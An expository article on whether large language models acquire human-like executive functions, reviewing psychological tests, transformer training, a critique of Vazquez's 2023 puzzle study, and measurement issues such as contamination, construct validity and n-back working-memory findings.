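# Whether Large Language Models Develop Executive Functions as a By-product of Training

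## Executive functions in people and the training of language models

Executive functions are the mental abilities that control thought and action in pursuit of a goal. People use them to keep a phone number in mind while looking for a pen, hold back a rude reply, or give up a method that has stopped working. Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (Vazquez, 2023) asks whether these models develop executive functions like those of humans as part of their learning. The answer depends on what psychologists mean by executive functions, how they measure them, and how developers train the models.

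### What the term covers

The idea of executive functions grew out of work with patients who had damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. Some did well on intelligence tests but could not manage their everyday lives because they had trouble regulating their behaviour. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) describes executive functions as general-purpose mechanisms that regulate other mental processes. It also warns against treating "executive" and "frontal" as synonyms, since some patients with frontal damage pass the usual tests of executive function and some with damage elsewhere fail them badly.

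Most researchers recognise three core executive functions. *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013) sets them out in a widely used scheme. One of these, working memory, means holding information for a short time while using or changing it, as in mental arithmetic. Diamond distinguishes it from short-term memory, which means holding information without using or changing it. Miyake and colleagues study a part of working memory they call updating, which means replacing items that no longer matter with newer ones that do.

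Inhibition is the suppression of a habitual response or a distraction in favour of what the task requires. Miyake and colleagues exclude the sense used for artificial neural networks, where "inhibition" usually means that one unit lowers the activity of another through a negative connection. The distinction matters for any comparison with machines because this kind of inhibition need not involve deliberate control.

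Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change the rule one follows when the task or the feedback changes. Diamond treats it as building on the other two executive functions, inhibition and working memory, because a person who switches has to suppress the old rule and hold the new one in mind. Three-year-olds lack this flexibility. They can sort cards by colour, but when an adult asks them to sort by shape instead, they keep sorting by colour, even though they can state the new rule correctly.

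Planning means choosing present steps because of the later goal they lead to. Diamond classes it with reasoning and problem-solving as a higher-level function built from the three core ones. Miyake and colleagues left planning out of their list of basic functions, partly because simpler functions are easier to define precisely.

Executive functions matter most when a task is new. With practice, people perform it with little deliberate control, and Diamond notes that thinking about a well-learned skill can even make them perform it worse. An expert may therefore need executive functions far less than a beginner does to solve the same puzzle.

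### Stores and a central executive

Much of the vocabulary comes from a model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) traces the model to the question of what short-term memory is for. The question was complicated by a patient who had a severely reduced memory span but no obvious general deficit in his thinking. Baddeley and Hitch imitated his condition in healthy adults by filling their short-term memory with irrelevant material while the participants reasoned, read prose or learned lists of words. A full load moderately impaired all three activities, while a load well below the person's span caused little or no impairment.

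Short-term storage could therefore be only a part of working memory. Baddeley and Hitch attributed the rest to a "central executive", a limited pool of attention that directs mental work and draws on two stores. The phonological loop holds speech sounds, which fade quickly unless the person rehearses them silently. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. Baddeley later added a third store, the episodic buffer, which combines material from different sources.

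Critics objected that the central executive was a homunculus, a little person inside the head who does whatever the theory leaves unexplained. A model by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice provided part of the reply. In familiar situations, learned routines compete and the winner runs automatically. When that competition fails, or the situation is new, a supervisory system of limited capacity biases the competition towards the routine that suits the goal. The model explains when control is needed better than it explains how control works, and Hitch and colleagues still regard executive control as the main open problem. They add that computer simulations of the phonological loop, a short-term store, reproduce many features of human recall without containing an executive.

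### The tests

Digit span is the oldest and simplest memory test in common use. The examiner reads out a list such as 5, 2, 8, and the person repeats it in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span). The score is usually the length of the longest list the person repeats correctly. Diamond counts forward span as a test of short-term memory only. Backward span comes closer to testing working memory, unless the person can picture the digits and read them off from the end.

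The n-back test requires constant updating. Items appear one at a time, and the person responds whenever the current item matches the one *n* places earlier. In a 2-back run of B, K, B, the person should respond to the second B. *Miyake Revisited* (Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues, 2026) reports that 247 young adults missed about 9% of the matches in a 2-back test with pictures. Diamond points out that n-back also requires sustained and selective attention, and prefers to call it a test of executive functions in general.

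The classic test of inhibition is the Stroop test. The word BLUE appears in red ink, and the person has to say "red". Reading the word is the stronger habit, so this is an incongruent trial, one on which the habitual or distracting response conflicts with the correct one. On a congruent trial, such as BLUE in blue ink, the two agree. The flanker test creates a similar conflict with distractors. The middle arrow in a row of five points right, its neighbours point left, and the person must report the direction of the middle one. People respond more slowly when the neighbours point the other way. In a go/no-go test, the person might press a button for every green square and do nothing when a blue one appears. Demeyer and colleagues' participants wrongly pressed the button on about 11% of the trials on which they should have done nothing.

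The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures flexibility. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of the figures on them, and the person has to discover the sorting rule from feedback alone. After a run of correct sorts (eight in the version that Miyake and colleagues used), the rule changes without announcement, for example from colour to shape. Perseverative errors, in which the person keeps using the old rule after it has stopped working, indicate inflexibility. The students in that study made an average of 32 such errors over as many as 288 cards.

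The Tower of Hanoi is the usual test of planning. Disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the person must rearrange them one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move a tower of *n* disks to another peg, the person must move the upper *n* − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 15 for four. The score is either the total number of moves or the number beyond that minimum. Miyake and colleagues set two problems that each needed at least 15 moves, and the students they tested took an average of 46 moves to solve both.

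### What a score shows about a person

In most of these tests the raw number of correct answers is poor evidence. Healthy adults seldom name the wrong colour in the Stroop test, and somebody who is slow throughout may just be slow. Psychologists therefore look at a cost, the difference between a condition that needs control and one that does not:

Stroop cost = response time on incongruent trials − response time on congruent trials

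The subtraction removes much of what the two conditions share, such as the time it takes to see the colour and speak or press a key. Demeyer and colleagues found an average slowdown of 96 milliseconds. Miyake and colleagues, who used rows of coloured asterisks as the easy condition, found 166 milliseconds. The card-sorting measure depends on the kind of error people make, and the go/no-go measure depends on errors in trials where they should hold back a response.

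An effect can be well established in people in general and still be a poor measure of any one person. Nearly everyone shows a Stroop effect, but the differences between individuals are small and noisy. When Demeyer and colleagues split each participant's Stroop trials into random halves, the reliability of the effect was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the two halves ranked people identically. Miyake and colleagues had obtained 0.72 with a longer version of the task.

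A deeper difficulty is what psychologists call task impurity. Researchers can observe an executive function only through its effect on some other process, so every test of it also measures something else. The Stroop test requires reading and colour vision, and card sorting requires enough memory to keep the current rule available, so a low score on one test need not mean weak control. This affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers have described the card-sorting test as a measure of shifting, inhibition, problem-solving and categorisation, mostly without checking these descriptions.

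The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the danger. The recursive method described above involves planning, but it requires holding a stack of subgoals in mind, and most people prefer to make whichever move brings the disks visibly closer to the target. They make mistakes when the right move seems to lead away from the goal. In a study by Miyake and colleagues, 68% of first errors were on moves that required temporarily blocking the goal peg. Scores on the puzzle correlated with inhibition, and the researchers concluded that the Tower of Hanoi, as usually given, should not count as a planning test.

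### Three functions, or one

The remedy for task impurity is to give each person several tests of the same function, as different from one another as possible, and to extract statistically what they have in common. Each score is treated as

score = loading × ability + remainder

where the loading expresses how strongly the test depends on the shared ability and the remainder collects everything peculiar to that test, noise included. Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine simple tasks, three each for updating, inhibition and shifting (their name for cognitive flexibility), and compared rival accounts of the results. A model with one general ability fitted significantly worse than a model with three. So did a model with three unrelated abilities. The best account had three abilities that correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.63, which is the "unity and diversity" of the title.

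The separation was clearer for some pairs of functions than for others. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96, which only just excludes 1, the value expected if the two were the same. Later work also leaves room for doubt. Demeyer and colleagues preferred the three-part model too, but a single factor did better on one of their statistical criteria and a third model did better on another. No two of their nine tests correlated above 0.29. *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr et al., 2018), a review of 46 samples, found that the structure researchers most often accepted varied with the age of the people tested.

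Of the three functions, inhibition has the weakest support as a separate one. In several studies it did not form its own factor but merged with the factor common to all the tests, which some researchers interpret as the ability to keep a goal active. Diamond reports that computational modelers generally take this view, on the grounds that if the goal is held firmly enough, the right response wins without anything being suppressed. However, in some experiments older adults boosted the relevant stimulus normally but failed to suppress the irrelevant one, which is evidence against this view. The three-part scheme remains a good working description of young adults, but it is much less certain that the three functions are separate components of the mind.

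### How a language model produces text

The GPT models that Vazquez tested are transformers, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

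Training starts from random settings. The model receives text that people have written, and at each position the training program compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the hundreds of billions, to lower the loss. This first stage of training is called next-token pretraining. The formula has no term for remembering information, pursuing goals or following rules, so any such ability would have to arise because it helps with prediction.

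The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step. The numbers a model computes while processing text are called its activations. They differ from its parameters, which stay fixed after training. In each layer, an operation called attention first moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the activations at each position separately.

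Attention is a technical term here and only loosely resembles human attention. The layer uses the activations at each position to compute three more lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A large weight on "keys" brings in the information that the subject is plural. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

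The context window is the text that attention can draw on. It includes the user's request and whatever the model has written so far, and in current systems it can be as long as several books. Earlier words remain available in full, unlike the sounds in a phonological loop, which fade within seconds.

### From base model to reasoning model

A language model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer, but it may equally produce a list of similar questions, since web pages contain such lists.

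Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers, often with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They then train the model on preferences. People or another model judge which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. Post-training produces an assistant that does what the user asks.

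A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers give it problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics or code, let it make many attempts, and reinforce the ones that end correctly. The steps become part of the context window, so the model can use them as it continues. Writing them also gives the model more computation for a problem, because each additional token requires another pass through all the layers. The reward depends on reaching a correct result, which may be thousands of tokens ahead, whereas the pretraining loss is calculated for each token. Tests of a released assistant measure the combined effect of all these training stages.

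## What the hypothesis claims and what a test score can show

Anyone who answers yes to the question that Vazquez posed in May 2023, whether language models are developing human-like executive functions, makes four claims at once:

1. Language models pass the tests that psychologists use to measure executive functions.
2. They make the kinds of errors that people make on those tests.
3. They contain machinery that does the same job as executive functions do in people, which is to keep a goal or a rule active and let it decide between competing responses.
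4. Next-token pretraining produced this machinery, although nobody designed the training to do so.

A system can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A ten-line computer program can solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks without making the mistakes a person makes. A model could learn to make human mistakes from the many descriptions of them in its training text. It could also have the right internal mechanisms but have acquired them in post-training. Vazquez measured only whether the models passed, and took the results as preliminary evidence that the models might be acquiring abilities similar to human executive functions.

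### The water-filtering puzzle

Vazquez tested three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older "legacy" release of GPT-3.5. Each had three attempts at each task and received no worked examples. All three solved the three-disk Tower of Hanoi in the minimum seven moves on every attempt. Vazquez acknowledged that the solution might have been in their training data, since the puzzle is very popular. Researchers call it contamination when the text a model learned from includes the test items or their answers.

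To get around it, Vazquez disguised the puzzle as a problem about platforms that filter water and changed one of the rules. All three models tried to apply the Tower of Hanoi method, which gave a valid but needlessly long solution. On a scale where 1 is a perfect solution, average optimality was 0.30 for the legacy model, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4. Five programmers who received the same prompt averaged 0.94.

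A worked solution shows where the models went wrong. Three pieces, stacked small on medium on large, start at position 1 and must reach position 3. The Tower of Hanoi forbids putting the medium piece on the small one, so the small piece has to move repeatedly, and the solution takes seven moves: 1 to 3, 1 to 2, 3 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 2 to 3, 1 to 3. The changed rule lets the medium piece rest on the small one, which permits a solution in five moves: 1 to 2, 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 3, 2 to 3. Five is the minimum if the pieces must arrive in their original order, because the large piece has to arrive first and each of the other two must therefore move twice, once out of the way and once to position 3.

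Vazquez also added a hint that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-4's optimality fell to 0.0. It used four moves and broke the platforms on every attempt, and its solutions saved energy but left the water barely drinkable. The programmers put clean water ahead of energy. The puzzle therefore required judging which goal mattered more, as well as planning how to reach it.

In a person, sticking to the seven-move method would suggest weak inhibition or poor flexibility. The models may have had a similar problem, but to use the method at all, they had to recognise a familiar structure in an unfamiliar story, which is more than reciting a memorised text about disks and pegs. Vazquez changed the story and the rule together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. That would take two more versions, one with the new story and the old rule and one with disks and pegs and the new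 rule.

Several of the measures are poorly suited to language models. Vazquez measured planning efficiency by how long a model took to answer, which made GPT-3.5 the fastest planner. Response time depends largely on model size, answer length and server load, so a fast answer is not evidence of efficient planning. The optimality score did not account for illegal moves on the Tower of Hanoi. The legacy model once put a larger disk on a smaller one and still scored a perfect 1.0. Every model received the same figure for working memory load, which gives little support to the conclusion that they used working memory efficiently.

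The samples were also tiny. GPT-4's three attempts show how much its answers vary, but they can't replace a sample of different individuals. Vazquez conceded that the human group was small and biased towards people used to such problems. In October 2023 Vazquez withdrew the English version of the paper, explaining that the translation from Spanish had lost or misrepresented details and that this affected the results and conclusions. The numbers are best treated as an illustration of the method. They also come from early 2023 models, none of them a reasoning model, so they don't show what later systems can do.

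### From a test to an ability

Studies that treat a model's test score as a sign of an executive function, with this puzzle or any other, rely on the same argument:

- The test measures an executive function in people.
- It measures the same thing in a language model.
- The model passes the test.
- Therefore the model has the executive function.

Each step of this argument needs its own support when the argument is about a language model. The argument can seem harmless because people often make it about one another, and the second premise is usually safe to assume of people.

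### What the puzzle measures in people

Vazquez used the Tower of Hanoi to test planning and working memory, but it is a doubtful measure of either. Miyake and colleagues linked students' results on it to inhibition. When they predicted the number of moves from all three executive functions in their study, the weight was 0.33 for inhibition, 0.14 for updating (the part of working memory they studied) and −0.14 for shifting. Leaving out updating and shifting did not significantly worsen the prediction.

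The reason is that people prefer moves that bring the disks visibly closer to the goal. In the shortest solutions to the students' two problems, 26% of the moves took a disk away from its final place and 33% blocked the goal peg. Miyake and colleagues thought that people who used the recursive method instead might rely less on inhibition and more on updating. So even among people, the score measures different abilities depending on the strategy they use.

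It also depends on whether the task is new. Miyake and colleagues warn that repeated encounters can make a test less effective. If a person had memorized the seven moves, performing them would be evidence of a good memory but little evidence of planning. The same is largely true of a model whose training data contained the solution many times.

### Whether it measures the same thing in a model

A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this comparison to argue that psychological tests are instruments calibrated for a particular population. Their argument starts from a slightly fuller version of the equation that psychologists use to separate executive functions in people:

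*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

*X*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, ξ the underlying ability, λᵢ the loading and εᵢ the noise. The added term, αᵢ, is the score the item would yield if ξ were zero. Test developers estimate these values from the answers of a sample of people. Before they can compare another group with the first, they need what psychologists call measurement invariance:

*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

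Among individuals with the same ability *y*, the distribution of scores *F* must be the same whichever group *g* they belong to. Otherwise, equal scores need not indicate equal ability. A model that has memorised the Tower of Hanoi solution is an extreme case, because its α is close to full marks and its λ is close to zero, so it succeeds regardless of how well it can plan.

A score can also resemble a human score by accident. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires, on which people's average scores lie near the middle of a five-point scale (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample). Many of these questionnaires word some items in reverse and flip their scores, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can also end up near the middle. Tests of executive functions have a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*,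 Hu and Lewis (2024) gave language models an n-back task in which 8 of the 24 letters in each run were matches. A program that always answered "different" would be right two-thirds of the time, so Hu and Lewis also checked which earlier letter the model retrieved.

There is some direct evidence that human tests can lose their meaning when given to models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases higher scores went with the opposite behaviour. This is only a limited warning for tests of executive functions, because attitude questionnaires rely on what a model writes about itself, whereas a puzzle requires the model to perform a task.

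As with task impurity in people, the remedy is to give several different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires tests of the same ability to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If Stroop and go/no-go tests both measure inhibition in language models, models' scores on the two should correlate with each other more strongly than either correlates with scores on, say, a general knowledge test. Results from one puzzle and three closely related models cannot show this pattern.

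Few developers of AI tests go that far. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Where articles defined the ability being tested, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and only 16.0% of articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since on the 46 articles that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the gaps are large enough that a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures.

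### What counts as passing

Contamination threatens the third premise too, because a pass doesn't count if the model has already seen the answers. Bean and colleagues point out that memorised parts of answers, or closely related material, can also undermine a result. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because contamination had raised the original scores. A benchmark can lose its value even without leaked answers, because developers keep the methods that raise the score on it.

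The standard tests of executive functions are especially likely to appear in training data, because textbooks and websites have explained them for decades. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers not to reuse well-known human items word for word, and to compare several versions that differ in wording and setting. Programs can also generate new items for each test. Vazquez's disguised puzzle was an early attempt to avoid familiar items, and it was the most informative part of the experiment.

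There is also the question of what a pass would look like. GPT-3.5 passes the water puzzle if the standard is a valid solution and fails if it is the shortest one. The Stroop cost is harder to carry over to a model, because in people it is a difference in response times. A standard transformer performs roughly the same computation for every token of a given text, easy or hard, so the time it takes to produce a one-word answer has no comparable meaning. Researchers have to find a substitute, such as the extra errors on incongruent trials or the drop in the probability of the correct word:

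cost = log *p*(correct word on congruent trials) − log *p*(correct word on incongruent trials)

This keeps the logic of the human measure. Whether it measures the same thing is again a matter for evidence.

### When failure hides an ability

Inferring that a model lacks a function because it failed a test is no safer than inferring that it has the function because it passed. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, its underlying knowledge or capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object that appears to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

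A subject may still fail after researchers allow for such obstacles. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered its grammar. His failure to master the grammar is much better evidence of a missing ability than the other chimpanzees' failure to speak.

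Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: restrict machines as people are restricted, restrict people as machines are restricted, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The examples come from image recognition. Some networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Vazquez partly followed the second recommendation by giving the programmers the same prompt as the models.

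For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary demand is a difficulty in the test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank used 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families, and tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. To test whether a model knew that "Rachelle had bought that chair" is better English than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", they both asked it which sentence was more grammatical and checked which one it gave the higher probability, which does not require the model to understand a question. In two tests of reasoning, they compared having the model write out the answer with having it choose between given answers.

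The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns (*p* = 0.009), grammaticality (*p* = 0.046) and predicting the last word of a passage (*p* = 0.005). Training had a similar effect. When Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points during pretraining, its ability with number patterns and word prediction appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

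The exception was the test closest to inhibition, where the link between model size and the gap was not significant. In one such problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50, since the chair then costs $11.50. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. The small ones slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but favoured strange answers over both. An easier format does not remove the temptation, because the problem is designed to test it.

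In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give two more reasons why a model may fail to show an ability it has. The first is too little computation. They describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks in jars, where somebody needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The second reason is interference. Researchers who trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, found that a general method could form inside the network while memorised answers still caused errors on new problems.

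These explanations could excuse almost any failure, so they need a limit. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This independence is usually easy to judge for grammar or arithmetic but much harder for executive functions, because the auxiliary demands that psychologists worry about in children include remembering several things at once and holding back a response, which are themselves executive functions. If a model misreads the story about water filters, we learn little about its planning from its failure. If it understands the story but falls back on the Tower of Hanoi method out of habit, the habit is interference in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, but a test of inhibition also requires resisting such a habit. The same problem arises with the n-back test, where Hu and Lewis attribute part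 of some models' poor results to misunderstanding the task.

### Whether the machinery has to be human

Even if a model passes a new, well-designed set of tests, a sceptic can object that it does so differently from people and therefore lacks the executive function. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns of "measurement phantoms", regularities in language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. It also argues that models often fail in ways that people do not, which suggests that models work differently.

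Millière and Rathkopf object to treating every such difference as a disqualification, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a system that looks up answers in a giant table of memorised sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum missing from the table. But a network that has learned a general method can add, even if no person has ever used that method. Their standard is how general and flexible the method is. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since those are the ones psychologists know, but treat them only as a starting point. They also argue that if the definition of an ability includes the biological material it runs on, no computer could have it, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

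This argument seems right for the claim that models contain machinery that does the same job. Psychologists have always defined the central executive by its job and still do not know in detail how people do that job, so it would be odd to require a model to do it the same way. However, the argument does not support the claim that the functions are *human-like*, which is part of the hypothesis because Vazquez asked about functions similar to ours. A model might control its responses by a general method quite unlike the way people do it. It would then have executive functions in the broad sense, but the hypothesis in its original form would be false.

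The human side of the comparison also needs scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the tendency to score other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. Miyake and colleagues' students took far more moves than necessary on the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that always finds the shortest solution is less like a typical student than one that sometimes takes extra moves. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question whether researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks meant for people at all. For many purposes they may be right, but the hypothesis is about a likeness to people, so testing it requires examining both models and people.

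### Scores, errors, probes and interventions

A test score is the weakest of the four main kinds of evidence on whether a model contains mechanisms for control. The same score could come from memorisation, a shortcut that happens to work on the chosen items, or a general method. Scores are more informative when the items are new and the researcher varies the wording and the rules separately, because a shortcut is then likely to fail on some of them. Scores are still indispensable, because without reliable behaviour there is nothing for the mechanisms to explain.

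The pattern of errors is more informative than the score, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of the items correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so their results would agree on 68%. Agreement well above that figure suggests that the same items are hard for both. The evidence is stronger if a theory of human control predicts which items these will be, such as incongruent trials or moves that block the goal peg. This evidence is limited because language models learn from human writing. The larger models' preference for the $3 coat could come from a failure to suppress a quick answer, or from training on text in which many people gave that answer.

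Probes look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether information can be read from activations. To look for the rule in a card-sorting test, a researcher could run the model on several hundred prompts, half with colour as the current rule and half with shape, and record the activations at one layer each time. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

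*p*(shape) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations. The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on some of the prompts. If the probe identifies the rule on the remaining prompts, the layer contains information about the rule.

If the prompt states the rule, the activations will almost certainly contain some trace of it, whether or not the model uses that information. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does. A successful probe can therefore help researchers decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence of how the model works.

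A causal intervention tests whether the information affects the model's output. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the card-sorting example, the researcher could copy the activations that seem to carry the rule from a run where the rule is shape into a run where it is colour. If those activations control the sorting, the model should start to sort by shape. A random change of the same size should not have this effect, and the model should still recognise colours and shapes, since otherwise the researcher may just have damaged it.

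Interventions are the strongest of the four, but the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in normal use, in which case the model's reaction is little evidence of how it usually works. A mechanism that controls responses in one card game may also be specific to that game. Executive functions are general-purpose by definition, so to count as one, the same mechanism should control the choice of response in other tasks too, preferably ones with different materials and wording.

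Intervening on a finished assistant such as ChatGPT also cannot show which stage of training produced the mechanism. To find that out, researchers need to compare a base model with its post-trained version, or follow one model through pretraining, as Hu and Frank did with OLMo 7B.

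## Working memory in language models

Researchers use the term "working memory" for three different things in language models: the text in the context window, the activations a model stores for earlier tokens, and the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) survey memory in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with outside tools. They find that terms are used so inconsistently that papers on "agent memory" can differ drastically in what they study. They use "working memory" for whatever an agent manages during a single task, in any form, but the form matters a great deal when comparing models with people.

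### What a model can look back at

In a digit span test, a person has to remember the digits after they have been presented, but a language model still has access to them. As long as the list fits in the context window, later digits do not displace earlier ones. The model therefore only has to copy the list, in the original order for forward span and in reverse for backward span.

While a language model writes, the program that runs it stores the keys and values already computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These stored activations can contain results that appear nowhere in the text, such as a running total after a list of payments. But they add no information from outside the text, because the same model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same tokens. A model can therefore remember a choice it has not written down only if it can work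 out that choice from the text.

When a model writes out its steps, its intermediate results become text that it can process like any other. People do the same with pencil and paper, which psychologists do not allow when they measure working memory.

Scores depend heavily on whether the text can be reread. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Besides digit span and n-back, the tests involved stories, maps and crafting recipes that the people could no longer see when they answered. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while the people averaged 6.88 digits.

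Telling the models to behave like participants in a psychology experiment did not make their digit span scores more like people's, but a memory module with room for four short notes did. The limit of four came from the common estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information. The model read the material, wrote its notes and then had to answer from them alone. Wang and colleagues measured likeness as one minus the distance between the distributions of human and model scores, so 1 means identical distributions. On digit span, the module raised this figure by as much as 0.61, for Qwen3-8B. Recent models therefore show a human-like limit on these tests only when researchers impose one. Even with the module, the models did not always forget the same things as people.

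### The n-back dispute

The claim that language models have a human-like memory limit began with an older model. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 the n-back test with 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels. The letters arrived one at a time, and the model had to answer "m" for a match and "–" otherwise. They scored the answers with a measure from signal detection theory:

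*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches it wrongly reports as matches. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a *d′* of about 2, while rates of 69% and 31% give about 1. Always answering "no match" does not raise a model's *d′*.

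Gong and colleagues defined the limit of capacity as the point where the score fell to about 1. GPT-3.5 reached this limit at 3-back, and neither feedback after each letter nor an instruction to reason step by step removed the decline. Symbols scattered among the letters worsened the model's performance, much as distractions worsen people's. Because people also do markedly worse at 3-back, Gong and colleagues suggested that the low-level mechanisms in people and the model might be similar, at least in some respects.

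However, the figure of three depended on where the researchers set the threshold, and 3-back was the hardest level they tested. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it on harder levels because of the cost.

Hu and Lewis suspected that some models were doing another task. They reused the letter sequences but had each model name the earlier letter as well as judge whether it matched. In the following short sequence, the instructions call for 2-back:

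| Letter shown | Letter two back | Correct answer | Letter one back | Answer under a 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | none | different | none | different |
| k | none | different | f | different |
| f | f | identical | k | different |
| t | k | different | f | different |
| t | f | different | t | identical |
| k | t | different | t | different |

At the fourth letter, both rules give the answer "different", so the judgement alone doesn't show which rule the model is following. The letter it names does, since that would be k under 2-back and f under 1-back. At the sixth letter, the named letter doesn't distinguish the rules either, because both lead to t. A model with a poor memory should name letters from various positions, whereas one that names the previous letter every time is remembering well but doing 1-back instead of 2-back.

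The weakest models fitted this second description. Qwen 1.5 14B Chat retrieved the right letter every time at 1-back but only 9% of the time at 2-back, where it consistently kept following the 1-back rule. Ten rounds of short examples with corrections did not teach it the task. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B were right about half the time at 2-back. Gemma started with the correct rule and drifted to 1-back about halfway through the sequence. When Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its earlier responses, it became more likely to keep giving 1-back answers.

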